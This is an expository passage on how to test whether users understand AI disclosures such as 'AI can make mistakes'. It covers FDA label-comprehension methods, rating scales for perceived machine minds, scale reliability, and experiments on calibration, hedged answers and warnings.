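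The FDA accepted the label anyway, though it recommended that companies try to improve the instruction. Its reviewers pointed out that 44 of the 69 people who got the answer wrong mentioned calling 911, but only after waiting or only if the friend didn't wake up. They also argued that having naloxone with a label understood slightly less well than planned was far better than having no naloxone. That argument is reasonable for a drug that saves lives, but it would be hard to make for a chatbot's notice, which the company can easily reword and test again.

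### Working out the pass mark

The rule that the lower end of the interval must clear the target protects against lucky samples. If 91% of 300 people understand a notice, the true figure among all users could easily be below 90%. One common way to calculate the interval is the Wilson method, which gives the lower end as

lower end = [p + z²/(2n) − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the proportion of correct answers, n is the number of people and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Suppose the lower end must exceed 90%. With 279 correct answers out of 300 (93%), it is 89.5%, and the notice fails. With 282 (94%), it is 90.7%, and the notice passes. The lowest passing score is 281.

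In simpler form, the rule is that a notice passes if p is greater than T + z × √(T(1 − T)/n), where T is the target. The pass mark falls as the number of participants grows. With a target of 90%, a notice needs 96 correct answers out of 100 to pass, but only 919 out of 1,000.

A good notice can therefore fail a small test. In a test with 300 people, a notice that 93% of all users would understand would pass only a little more than a third of the time, while one that 95% would understand would pass nearly 90% of the time. The FDA advises companies to test enough people that a label with the comprehension rate they expect has an 80 to 90% chance of passing.

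For naloxone, the agency used the Clopper-Pearson method, which is usually a little stricter than the Wilson method. Both put the lower end of the confidence interval for "call 911 immediately" at 87.9%. By the Wilson method, the label needed 655 correct answers and got 641. The reviewers later decided that three of the wrong answers should have counted as correct, which would still have left it 11 short.

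The FDA bases the target for comprehension on the harm a misunderstanding could do, though there is no formula for calculating it. By that principle, the disclosure "can make mistakes" needs a higher target on a chatbot that answers questions about medicines than on one that suggests films.

### Scoring answers in people's own words

How researchers decide which open answers count as correct can matter more than the statistics. In the naloxone study, 96.5% of people gave a correct or acceptable account of what the drug is for, but only 60.1% gave a strictly correct one. Among people with low literacy, the strict figure was 39.2%. With a threshold of 80%, the message passed when acceptable answers counted, but it would have failed by about 20 points if only strictly correct answers had counted.

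Researchers should write the scoring rule, with examples, before they see the answers. For the AI notice, "It's a program, and some answers could be wrong even if they look fine" might earn full credit. "Don't trust it" might earn partial credit, and "It's still being built" might earn none.

Two people should then score the answers independently, without knowing which version of the notice each participant saw. Their raw agreement rate can overstate how reliable the scoring is, because some agreement happens by chance. If each coder marks 85% of answers as correct, they would agree on 74.5% by chance alone (0.85² + 0.15²). If they actually agree on 90%, Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is (90 − 74.5) / (100 − 74.5), or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. A result like that usually means the scoring rule is vague about some kind of answer, and the coders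 should find out which kind before they resolve their disagreements.

Checking only a sample of the scored answers may miss errors in the hard cases. The FDA rechecked three questions for a random 10% of participants and found no problems. But when its reviewers read the longer answers about what to do in an overdose, they found several that the contractor had scored wrongly.

### Can a notice be fixed?

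The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider would expect little from this testing. Laws that make companies disclose information are popular, but Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their book, argues that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011), in *The Failure of Mandated Discourse*, argue that it fails most importantly because people can't make good use of the information, and partly because of the politics behind such laws and the incentives of the companies that have to comply.

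*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies and found that about 76% of participants understood that they could leave a trial at any time, but only 52% understood randomisation, the use of chance to decide who gets which treatment. Neither figure had improved in 30 years. More elaborate presentation doesn't necessarily help. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* found that 87.3% of people who read a text scored at least five out of seven for comprehension, and that adding any of three kinds of video made no difference.

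The consent form used in Tanzania ran to 4,705 words in English, whereas the AI notice "I am an AI and can make mistakes" has eight. Few people will find the notice too long or too technical, but it contains little they don't already know and nothing they can act on. People in the survey by Kelley and colleagues rated "AI can make mistakes" as less helpful than "Verify the results", and some wanted to know how to verify them or how often AI is wrong. These preferences don't show which wording people understand better, but they suggest what to test next.

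Critics reply that Ben-Shahar and Schneider generalise too far. *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, says they ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. There is also evidence that people can understand a notice that designers have tested and revised. *An Innovative Health Literacy Approach Designed to Improve Patient Understanding* reports on leaflets for 17 drug products that were developed this way and tested on 1,197 people. Average scores were at least 86% for every product, even among people with low health literacy, but these averages don't show how much the testing helped.

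Comparing designs is more informative on that point. In 2010 Patrick Gage Kelley and three colleagues published an online experiment on website privacy policies with 764 participants. Some saw a policy in a standardised format, such as a table modelled on nutrition labels, and others saw ordinary text. Those who saw a standardised format found information faster and more accurately.

These results count against the claim that disclosure "cannot be fixed", at least for comprehension, but they don't address Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main objection, which is about use. According to *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, 95% of people in one study understood the dose of omeprazole, a heartburn drug, and 91% understood that they should take it for 14 days. But people may do worse at deciding whether a drug is suitable for them, because they have to combine several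 pieces of information. The FDA cautions companies that comprehension results do not predict behaviour, and it often relies on a separate study in which people use the drug.

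## Rating scales for the mind people see in an AI

Researchers usually measure what people believe about a chatbot's mind with a rating scale, a set of questions (called items) whose answers they combine into one score. Many of these scales began as tools for comparing robots, or for comparing people with each other. A researcher who picks the wrong scale can miss a real change in belief or report a change that never happened.

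| Scale | What it was built to measure | Sample item | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godspeed (anthropomorphism part) | Users' impressions of a particular robot | Machinelike / Humanlike | Five points between the two words |
| IDAQ | A person's general tendency to anthropomorphise | "To what extent does the average fish have free will?" | 0 to 10 |
| Agency and experience | How people compare different kinds of beings | Which of two characters is more capable of feeling hungry | Five points, from much more the one to much more the other |
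| Body, heart and mind | Which mental capacities people think go together | How capable a robot is of feeling embarrassed | A rating for each of 40 capacities |

### Godspeed

*Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* (Bartneck, Croft and Kulic, 2009) offers the Godspeed questionnaire to engineers who want to test their robots on users but have no training in psychology. It has 24 items, each a pair of opposites. The five pairs for anthropomorphism are fake/natural, machinelike/humanlike, unconscious/conscious, artificial/lifelike and moving rigidly/moving elegantly. The other pairs cover animacy (how alive the robot seems), likeability, intelligence and safety.

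A chatbot doesn't move, so researchers drop the last anthropomorphism pair, which is about movement. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) dropped it and labelled all five points of each remaining pair. The middle point of one pair read "Neither unconscious nor conscious". A user who thinks it is an open question whether the chatbot is conscious has no good answer on such a scale, because if she ticks the middle, the researcher will count her as seeing the chatbot as halfway to conscious.

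Only one of the four remaining pairs is plainly about a mind. If a disclosure lowered the rating on that pair by one point and left the others unchanged, the average would fall by only a quarter of a point. A user can also find a chatbot natural and humanlike while sure that it feels nothing.

The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) lists the Godspeed questionnaire as meeting four of 13 criteria for developing a scale. The unmet criteria include a factor analysis, which shows which items belong together, and a test of validity, which shows whether a scale measures what it is named for. Ho and MacDorman (2017), in *Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect*, report correlations of 0.67 to 0.89 among the scores for anthropomorphism, animacy and likeability, and conclude that these may not be distinct concepts. In a disclosure experiment, a notice could therefore lower the anthropomorphism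 score merely by irritating people and making them like the chatbot less. Ho and MacDorman offer a humanness scale, but they developed it for androids and animated characters, and one of its pairs is mechanical movement/biological movement.

Bartneck and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They expected anthropomorphism and animacy to overlap, because being alive is part of being humanlike, and they included the item artificial/lifelike in both scales. They advised researchers who use both to check how strongly the scores correlate. They argued for publishing early because engineers could not wait for a mature theory and were making up their own untested questionnaires, so nobody could compare results. They intended the scores for comparing designs and warned against reading them as absolute values. Bartneck (2023), in *Godspeed Questionnaire Series*, gathers translations into 19 languages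 and stresses the benefit of making such instruments openly available.

That is a reasonable defence of using Godspeed to choose between two robots. It also covers part of what a disclosure experiment needs, since the experiment compares the same chatbot with and without a notice. But wide use doesn't make up for the missing evidence about what the score means. A lower Godspeed score can show that people found the chatbot less humanlike, but not that they stopped believing it has feelings.

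### Why the IDAQ is the wrong outcome

People differ widely in how readily they see minds in things that aren't human. Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010) published the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) in *Who Sees Human?* to measure this difference, which they regard as stable. They found that scores predict how much moral concern, responsibility and trust a person gives to an agent.

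The HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025) lists all 15 items and marks the scale as meeting nine of the 13 criteria. Five items are about animals, five about nature and five about technology. For example, people rate how much a cheetah experiences emotions, the wind has intentions and a car has free will. Each item is rated from 0 to 10, so total scores range from 0 to 150.

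The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) comes with fifteen control items about non-mental qualities. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory-of-mind in brain and behaviour* quotes one about how lethargic the average camera is. These items help to identify people who give high ratings to everything. In *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism*, younger adults averaged 53 on the IDAQ and older adults 40, but the two groups scored almost the same on the control items (88 and 87), so the younger adults were not just giving higher ratings in general.

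The IDAQ total is a poor measure of a disclosure's effect on beliefs about a chatbot. It includes items on things like fish and the ocean, which a notice about a chatbot gives nobody a reason to see differently. No item mentions a chatbot, and only the ones about computers, robots and technology in general come close. Suppose a notice lowers each of those three ratings by two points, which would be a large change. The total would fall by only six points out of 150. The figures in *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism* imply a standard deviation of roughly 23 points, so the effect size d would be about 0.26. On a single question about the chatbot, with a standard deviation of three points, the same two-point fall would give a d of 0.67. A disclosure could also change beliefs about one chatbot without changing IDAQ scores at all.

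The IDAQ is useful as a background variable. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) studied what happens when users learn that a model's answers vary by chance. It used the IDAQ to measure each participant's general tendency to anthropomorphize, and Godspeed's anthropomorphism items to rate the system they had just used. A researcher can then test whether a disclosure works differently on people who anthropomorphize more in general.

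IDAQ scores predict people's views of particular machines less well than one might expect. In *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, a study of robots as pets, they explained about 6% of the variation in how alive people thought the robots were. If the figure were similar for chatbots, adjusting for IDAQ scores would reduce the number of participants needed by only about 6%. Participants should complete the questionnaire before the disclosure, preferably on another day, because its 15 questions about the minds of things such as cars and mountains may prompt them to think about the chatbot's mind too.

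### Agency and experience

Researchers can ask people which mental capacities something has, rather than how humanlike it seems. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, ran online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, an adult man, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, a respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgement, such as which character they liked more. The analysis used 2,399 completed surveys, covering 18 capacities and six personal judgements.

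Gray and colleagues averaged the answers for each character and used factor analysis to find groups of ratings that rise and fall together. They found two groups. The first, which they called experience, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy, and accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. The second, which they called agency, included self-control, morality, memory and planning, and accounted for 8%. Respondents rated God high on agency and low on experience.

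A factor loading shows how closely a capacity goes with a group, and values near 1 mean a close match. Gray and colleagues report that hunger loads 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, so it is a clear sign of experience. Consciousness loads 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, so if a disclosure lowers people's ratings of a chatbot's consciousness, a researcher can't tell from that item whether they now think it feels less or plans less. Scott, Niess and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Mind?*, call consciousness a "heavily conflated term", which is another reason not to rely on a single question about it.

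### Body, heart and mind

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, replicated the 2007 result but argued that people usually misinterpret it. Each respondent in the 2007 study had compared characters on a single capacity, so the averages for joy and pain may rank babies, frogs and robots in much the same order even if people don't think joy and pain belong together.

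Weisman and colleagues therefore had each participant rate one being on 40 capacities. In their first study, 200 people judged a beetle and 205 judged a robot. They chose these because people disagree about what beetles and robots can do, and the disagreements reveal which capacities people accept or reject together. Three more studies followed, the last with 21 beings and objects from an adult human to a stapler. All four produced the same three groups:

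- Body covers physical sensations and needs, such as hunger, pain, tiredness and fear.
- Heart covers social emotions and moral capacities, such as embarrassment, pride, guilt and telling right from wrong.
- Mind covers perceiving and using information, such as remembering, recognising someone, seeing and working toward a goal.

This method suits a disclosure test better, because the test compares people's beliefs about one chatbot rather than about a chatbot and a frog. It also gives more precise predictions. A notice that a companion is "unable to feel human emotion", as in the New York Assembly's bill, should lower ratings of embarrassment and pride but not of remembering. Items about the body will probably be of little use, because nearly everyone will say that a chatbot can't get hungry, with or without a notice, so those ratings can hardly fall.

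Two results suggest that people may read an item differently than the researcher intended. "Holding beliefs" grouped with the heart and "having free will" with the body. Weisman and colleagues suspect that people took "beliefs" to mean moral or personal convictions, and "free will" to mean being able to start doing something without an outside cause. A researcher who asks whether a chatbot has beliefs, intending to measure cognition, may therefore get answers about convictions.

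### What researchers use on chatbots now

In studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly adapted older scales or assembled new lists from them. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) used seven statements about one particular agent, including "The agent has consciousness" and "The agent has desires", each answered on a seven-point scale. The statements resemble IDAQ items but are about the system in the experiment, so they could serve as an outcome measure. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) includes IDAQ-style questions about "conversational chatbots" in general, but the respondents were language models, so their answers are not evidence that the questions work on people.

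Lists of capacities give more detail, so a researcher can check whether a disclosure about feelings changed beliefs about feelings in particular. Colombatto and colleagues had people rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten states related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear and guilt. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, used 40 capacities drawn from two earlier lists to test the effect of short videos.

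Other scales have names that sound suitable but don't measure whether people see a mind in an AI. *Watching AI Think* (2026) used the Perceived Empathy in Technology Scale, which asks people to rate statements such as "The chatbot sympathized with me" on a slider from 0 to 100. A user may agree because the chatbot wrote sympathetic sentences, even if she doesn't believe it felt any sympathy. A disclosure might therefore change her beliefs about the chatbot without changing her rating.

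Even a slightly adapted scale needs to be tested again. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reworded statements that stressed an AI's dependence on its programming as positive statements about its independence. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read. When every statement is worded in the same direction, that habit raises their scores and makes the statements look more consistent than they are, so the original scale's high reliability doesn't automatically carry over to the new wording.

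*The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2025) presents a newly validated instrument that covers people's experience of interacting with artificial social agents generally, not just the mental capacities they credit to a chatbot. Anyone testing an AI's disclosure about its own mind will probably still have to choose capacities from the existing lists and try them out with the product's users.

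### Reliability, and how a noisy scale hides an effect

If several items measure the same belief, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of this consistency:

α = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the item variances) / (variance of the total score)]

where k is the number of items. If all the items have the same variance, the formula reduces to

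α = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Take four items with an average correlation of 0.3. Alpha is (4 × 0.3) / (1 + 3 × 0.3) = 1.2 / 1.9, or 0.63. Researchers commonly want at least 0.7.

Low reliability makes a disclosure look weaker than it is. Random error in the answers leaves the average difference between two groups the same but spreads the scores out, and d is the difference divided by the spread. If alpha is a fair estimate of reliability, then

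observed d = true d × √α

With an alpha of 0.63, a true effect of 0.5 shrinks to an observed effect of 0.5 × 0.79, or about 0.4. The researcher needs about 58% more participants to detect it with the same statistical power. Adding four more items that are equally well correlated is usually cheaper than recruiting more people, and it raises alpha to 0.77 and the observed effect to 0.44.

Chatbot researchers should lose little reliability by dropping Godspeed's item about movement. One early study with all five items had an alpha of 0.878. If the items correlate equally, the same formula gives an alpha of about 0.85 for four items.

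A scale can have a high alpha without measuring a single belief. Suppose four items about feelings correlate at 0.6 with each other, four items about planning do the same, and each feeling item correlates at only 0.2 with each planning item. The average correlation over all 28 pairs is 0.37 and alpha is 0.83, which looks good. Now suppose a disclosure lowers every feeling item by half a standard deviation and leaves the planning items unchanged. The effect size d is 0.60 on the average of the feeling items but 0.37 on the average of all eight, and a researcher couldn't tell from the eight-item score alone which belief had changed.

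Factor analysis would reveal the two groups of items. Researchers should run it on answers about the chatbot they are testing, because items that group together when people rate beetles and robots may not do so for a program that converses fluently and has no body. They should also decide before the experiment which items make up each score.

### Comparing ages, languages and years

Two groups can give the same answer and mean different things by it. A scale has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying belief get the same score whichever group they belong to. Researchers check for this by testing whether the items form the same factors in each group, with the same loadings and the same baseline ratings. Similar alphas don't establish invariance, because alpha only reflects how consistent the items are within each group. In *(Hu)man-Like Robots*, a five-item IDAQ had an alpha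 of 0.74 in English and 0.70 in German. Both versions were reasonably consistent, but a score of 12 in English may not reflect the same belief as a 12 in German.

Translation can change an item's meaning. French, for example, uses *conscience* for both consciousness and moral conscience. Bartneck and colleagues recommend translating the scale back into the original language to reveal such changes. *Predictors of explicit and implicit anthropomorphism in house facades* found that Germans averaged 38.4 out of 90 on a nine-item IDAQ, compared with 34.3 for Canadians and 33.3 for Danes. Germans may see more minds around them, but unless researchers have established invariance, the gap could also come from the wording or from national differences in how people answer rating scales.

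Age raises similar problems. Later work by Weisman and colleagues found that American children divide mental life into body, heart and mind by the age of seven to nine, so comparisons with adults are at least possible from then on. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* notes that the IDAQ is hard for some respondents because it requires abstract thought about whether objects have minds. *Kids See Human Too* presents a version for children.

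Bartneck and colleagues warned in 2009 that the same experiment might give different results twenty years later, because people's knowledge and expectations of robots would change. A company that finds lower scores in 2026 than in 2023 therefore can't conclude that its new notice caused the fall unless it also surveys a control group in 2026 that doesn't see the notice.

Random assignment removes most of these problems within a single experiment, since both arms contain the same mix of ages and languages. It doesn't help if the disclosure changes what a word means to people. Someone who has just read that an assistant "remembers" only by rereading stored text may rate its memory lower because she now takes the word more strictly, even though her expectations of what the assistant will do haven't changed.

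### When the question repeats the disclosure

Suppose a notice reads "I have no feelings", and the next screen asks whether the assistant has feelings. People who saw the notice will probably say no more often than people who didn't. Some will have changed their minds, but others may be repeating the notice, either because it is fresh in their memory or because they assume it is the answer the researcher wants. A scale with six differently worded items about feelings will have an excellent alpha, but it doesn't solve this problem, because people can answer all six from the sentence they just read.

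Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments with 2,702 people in total, describing an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. People who read that the AI was sentient rated it as more sentient. This alone is weak evidence about belief, since they may only have been accepting the description. But they also rated the AI as more autonomous, which was not part of the description of sentience, so they must have drawn that conclusion themselves.

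A test can use this by including items the disclosure never mentioned. If the disclosure is about feelings, these could be items from the heart group, such as pride, guilt and embarrassment. Someone who believes that the assistant feels nothing should also deny that it can be embarrassed. The instructions should ask participants for their own view, whether or not it agrees with anything they have read, because otherwise they could work out the answer from the disclosure without believing it.

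General judgements are even further from the notice's wording. One question could be "Overall, how much of a mind does this assistant have?" and another could be about harming it. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, how painful people would find it to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with the character's experience score but only 0.26 with its agency score. These correlations are across 13 very different characters, so they don't establish that one person would become less reluctant to harm a chatbot if she stopped believing it had feelings. A question about harm should therefore only supplement the questions about belief.

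The test also needs some capacities whose ratings should not change. If ratings of every capacity fall, people may have become more negative about the assistant in general, or concluded that the researchers wanted low ratings. Autonomy would be a poor choice because it changed along with sentience in the experiments by Pauketat and colleagues. A better item has a known answer unrelated to feelings, such as whether the assistant can add two numbers. The table shows the results a researcher might expect, compared with a control arm, if everyone responded to the notice in the same way.

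| Item, after the notice "I have no feelings" | People repeat the notice | People believe it | People mark everything down |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The assistant has feelings" | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| "The assistant can feel embarrassed" | Little change | Falls | Falls |
| "Overall, the assistant has a mind" | Little change | May fall | Falls |
| "The assistant can add two numbers" | No change | No change | Falls |

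The best prediction for the general judgement is "may fall", because a person can think without contradiction that something has a mind but no feelings. Real results will also mix the three patterns. If the item about feelings drops by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale and the one about embarrassment drops by 0.5, some people have probably changed their beliefs and others have repeated the notice. Subtracting one drop from the other won't show how many people did each, because the two items may have started at different levels and may differ in sensitivity.

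Retesting people a week or two later, without showing the notice again, reduces the influence of having just read it. Both arms have to be retested, because everyone may have used other chatbots in the meantime. If the difference on the feelings item has shrunk from 1.5 points to 0.2, the researcher still won't know whether people stopped repeating the notice or stopped believing it, but either way it had little lasting effect on their ratings. If the difference lasts, it is safer to compare everyone originally assigned to each arm, and report recall separately, than to compare only those who no longer remember the notice. People who have forgotten it can't be repeating it, but they may have cared less about the question from the start, so the comparison would no longer be random.

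## Testing belief through people's predictions and behaviour

People can give a rating without committing to anything, so researchers also look at what people expect an AI to do and how they act on its answers. This works best for an AI's statements about its own limits, because researchers can count its mistakes and compare the total with the number users expected.

### Predictions, bets and choices

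One way to test belief is to ask people what the AI will do next. Many of the Copilot users interviewed by Seymour and colleagues expected to get the same answer if they asked the same question later, as long as the underlying sources had not changed. A researcher can check this prediction by asking Copilot the same question twice. If a disclosure explains that answers vary by chance, people who believe it should stop predicting identical answers. Predictions are less useful for testing disclosures about an AI's mind, because a user who thinks her companion chatbot loves her and one who thinks it imitates love will both predict an affectionate reply.

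Researchers can also ask people to estimate how many of the AI's next 20 answers will be correct. They can check these estimates against the actual number, whereas two people who call an assistant "fairly reliable" may have very different error rates in mind. Asking about each answer separately gives more information, because it shows whether people can tell which answers are wrong.

Betting gives people a reason to take these estimates seriously. A researcher lets a user choose between winning £10 if the assistant's next answer is right and winning £10 if a ball drawn from a bag of 100 is red. If the user bets on the assistant when the bag holds 70 red balls but on the bag when it holds 80, she thinks the assistant has a 70 to 80% chance of being right. The prize is the same either way, so a dislike of risk shouldn't affect her choice.

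Many experiments record whether people take the AI's advice. Some people would have given the same answer anyway, so researchers need a comparison group that never sees the AI. Other experiments record what people confide to a chatbot, for example by counting words. Confiding is the hardest behaviour to interpret, since people may tell a chatbot a great deal either because they think it cares or because they think nobody is listening.

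*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) groups earlier experiments by whether they focused on scepticism, checking or reliance. These three can change separately, as can the steps from notice to belief.

### Calibration and discrimination

The calibration gap is the difference between how accurate users think an AI is and how accurate it actually is. Discrimination is how much more users trust the AI's right answers than its wrong ones. A warning can narrow the calibration gap without improving discrimination.

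Suppose an assistant gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. Users who saw no warning guess that it is right 85% of the time, and users who saw one guess 75%, so the warning cut the overestimate from 15 percentage points to 5. But both groups trust wrong answers as much as right ones. The table shows what happens if each group accepts the same percentage of answers as it guesses are right. The last row adds a third group that also accepts 75% of answers overall, but accepts 90% of the right ones and only 40% of the wrong ones.

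| Group | Calibration gap | Right answers accepted (of 700) | Wrong answers accepted (of 300) | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 15 points | 595 | 255 | 30% |
| Warning | 5 points | 525 | 225 | 30% |
| Warning, with discrimination | 5 points | 630 | 120 | 16% |

The warning kept users from accepting 30 wrong answers but also led them to reject 70 right ones. It did more harm than good unless accepting a wrong answer is more than 2.3 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

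The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If a user rates three right answers at 90%, 80% and 60% and two wrong answers at 70% and 50%, the right answer has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so her AUC is 0.83. Her average rating is 70%, but only 60% of the answers were right, which leaves a calibration gap of 10 points. A warning that lowered every rating by 10 points would close that gap and leave her AUC at 0.83.

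Errors can cancel out within one user's ratings, just as they can between users. She might be 90% sure of half the answers and 50% sure of the other half when 70% of each half are right. Researchers catch this with the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the ratings into bands and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = sum over bands of (answers in the band / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

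For this user the gap is zero, but the ECE is 20 points.

### What people think language models know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both calibration and discrimination in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They use "calibration gap" more narrowly, to mean the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's confidence, which they computed from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. But they also compared people's confidence with the model's accuracy.

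In the first experiment, 122 US adults each saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Two groups saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and a third saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. People generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. Their estimates were also worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUC of 0.59 to 0.60) than the models' own confidence was (0.75 to 0.78). The models' probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were wrong that readers did not get from the explanations. Knowing the subject didn't seem to help. With GPT-3.5, the calibration error was about 29 points both for people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic and for those who did not.

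Part of the overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, and the models answered only 50 to 63% of the resulting questions correctly. A participant who expected a more typical mix could therefore have guessed too high. The choice of questions would not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. All three models are now old, and people may judge current models' answers differently.

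### "I'm not sure"

A standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users find the wrong ones, but wording attached to a particular answer could. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 people explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose with each step in stated certainty, whichever model had written the explanation.

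People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of certainty. Yet they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones after a long explanation (an AUC of 0.54) than after the bare statement (0.57). A designer who adds a paragraph on why the model is unsure may therefore weaken the warning by raising users' trust.

The researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they kept only the cases in which wording and confidence happened to match. In those cases, both calibration and discrimination were better than with ordinary explanations. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation, because nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording consistently tracked its confidence.

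Honest wording is also limited by how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71, about average among the published results the paper reviews. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. If it hedged instead, users would see "I'm not sure" on those same right answers.

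In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such wording changes what people do. They gave 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose the hedged answers at random.

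| What people saw | Correct final answers when the AI was right | Correct final answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure" group, answers without the hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| "I'm not sure" group, answers with the hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| "It's not clear" group, answers without the hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| "It's not clear" group, answers with the hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

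Saying "I'm not sure" made people 8.4 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong answer but only 3 points less likely to follow a right one. The impersonal hedge also reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones (15.2 points against 11.7). The hedges were assigned at random and gave no clue to which answers were wrong, so people probably found the errors by checking. This breakdown was exploratory. In the planned main analysis, overall accuracy rose from 63.9% without hedges to 72.8% in the "I'm not sure" group, while the smaller rise in the impersonal group could have been due to chance. People with no AI scored 74.2%, though this AI was wrong half the time and a better one would have helped more.

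Steyvers and colleagues found no such rise in the accuracy of people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions, even where the wording matched the model's confidence. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Kim's participants, by contrast, could search the web. People who are warned that an answer is doubtful still need another source of information to do better.

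Kim's ratings alone would have been misleading. Scores for belief in the system's trustworthiness were 3.90 out of 5 without hedges and 3.86 with "I'm not sure", a difference well within chance, although behaviour had changed. All three groups with the AI also tended to agree that they understood when its answers might be wrong, yet the group that saw no hedges had followed its wrong answers two times out of three.

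People's reports of their own behaviour were also unreliable. For 64 to 72% of answers, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources, but they clicked a link for only 31 to 35%. Some may have counted reading the titles as reading the sources. Similarly, Seymour and colleagues found that citations made Copilot's answers seem more trustworthy to people who felt no need to check them. However, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people in which providing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike.

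### Warnings about the system as a whole

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested a disclaimer about training data. In October 2023 they showed 508 German adults a conversation in which a fictional chatbot, ChatAI, answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half the participants first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might have quality problems.

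The disclaimer had little effect. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below a Cohen's f of 0.15 (equivalent to a d of 0.30 for two groups) would be too small to matter. The estimated effects were 0.07 for the chatbot's trustworthiness, 0.06 for the credibility of its information and 0.10 for its objectivity. Only the effect on objectivity was statistically significant. People's existing attitude to chatbots was far more strongly related to trustworthiness, at 0.55.

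Many participants had not taken in the disclaimer. 55% failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's data sources, though excluding them did not produce an effect either. Treating lower trust as the goal is also a problem because everything ChatAI said about sunscreen was correct, so participants who trusted it less after the disclaimer would have been moving away from accurate information. Because participants saw only one conversation, which contained no errors, the experiment could not measure calibration or discrimination.

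In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or a series of cards describing the risks of language models. Some versions of the cards were specific to health, and some explained why the errors happen. Compared with the disclaimer, the cards lowered trust in AI for health information (d = 0.45), and the health-specific ones lowered it further. However, the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI.

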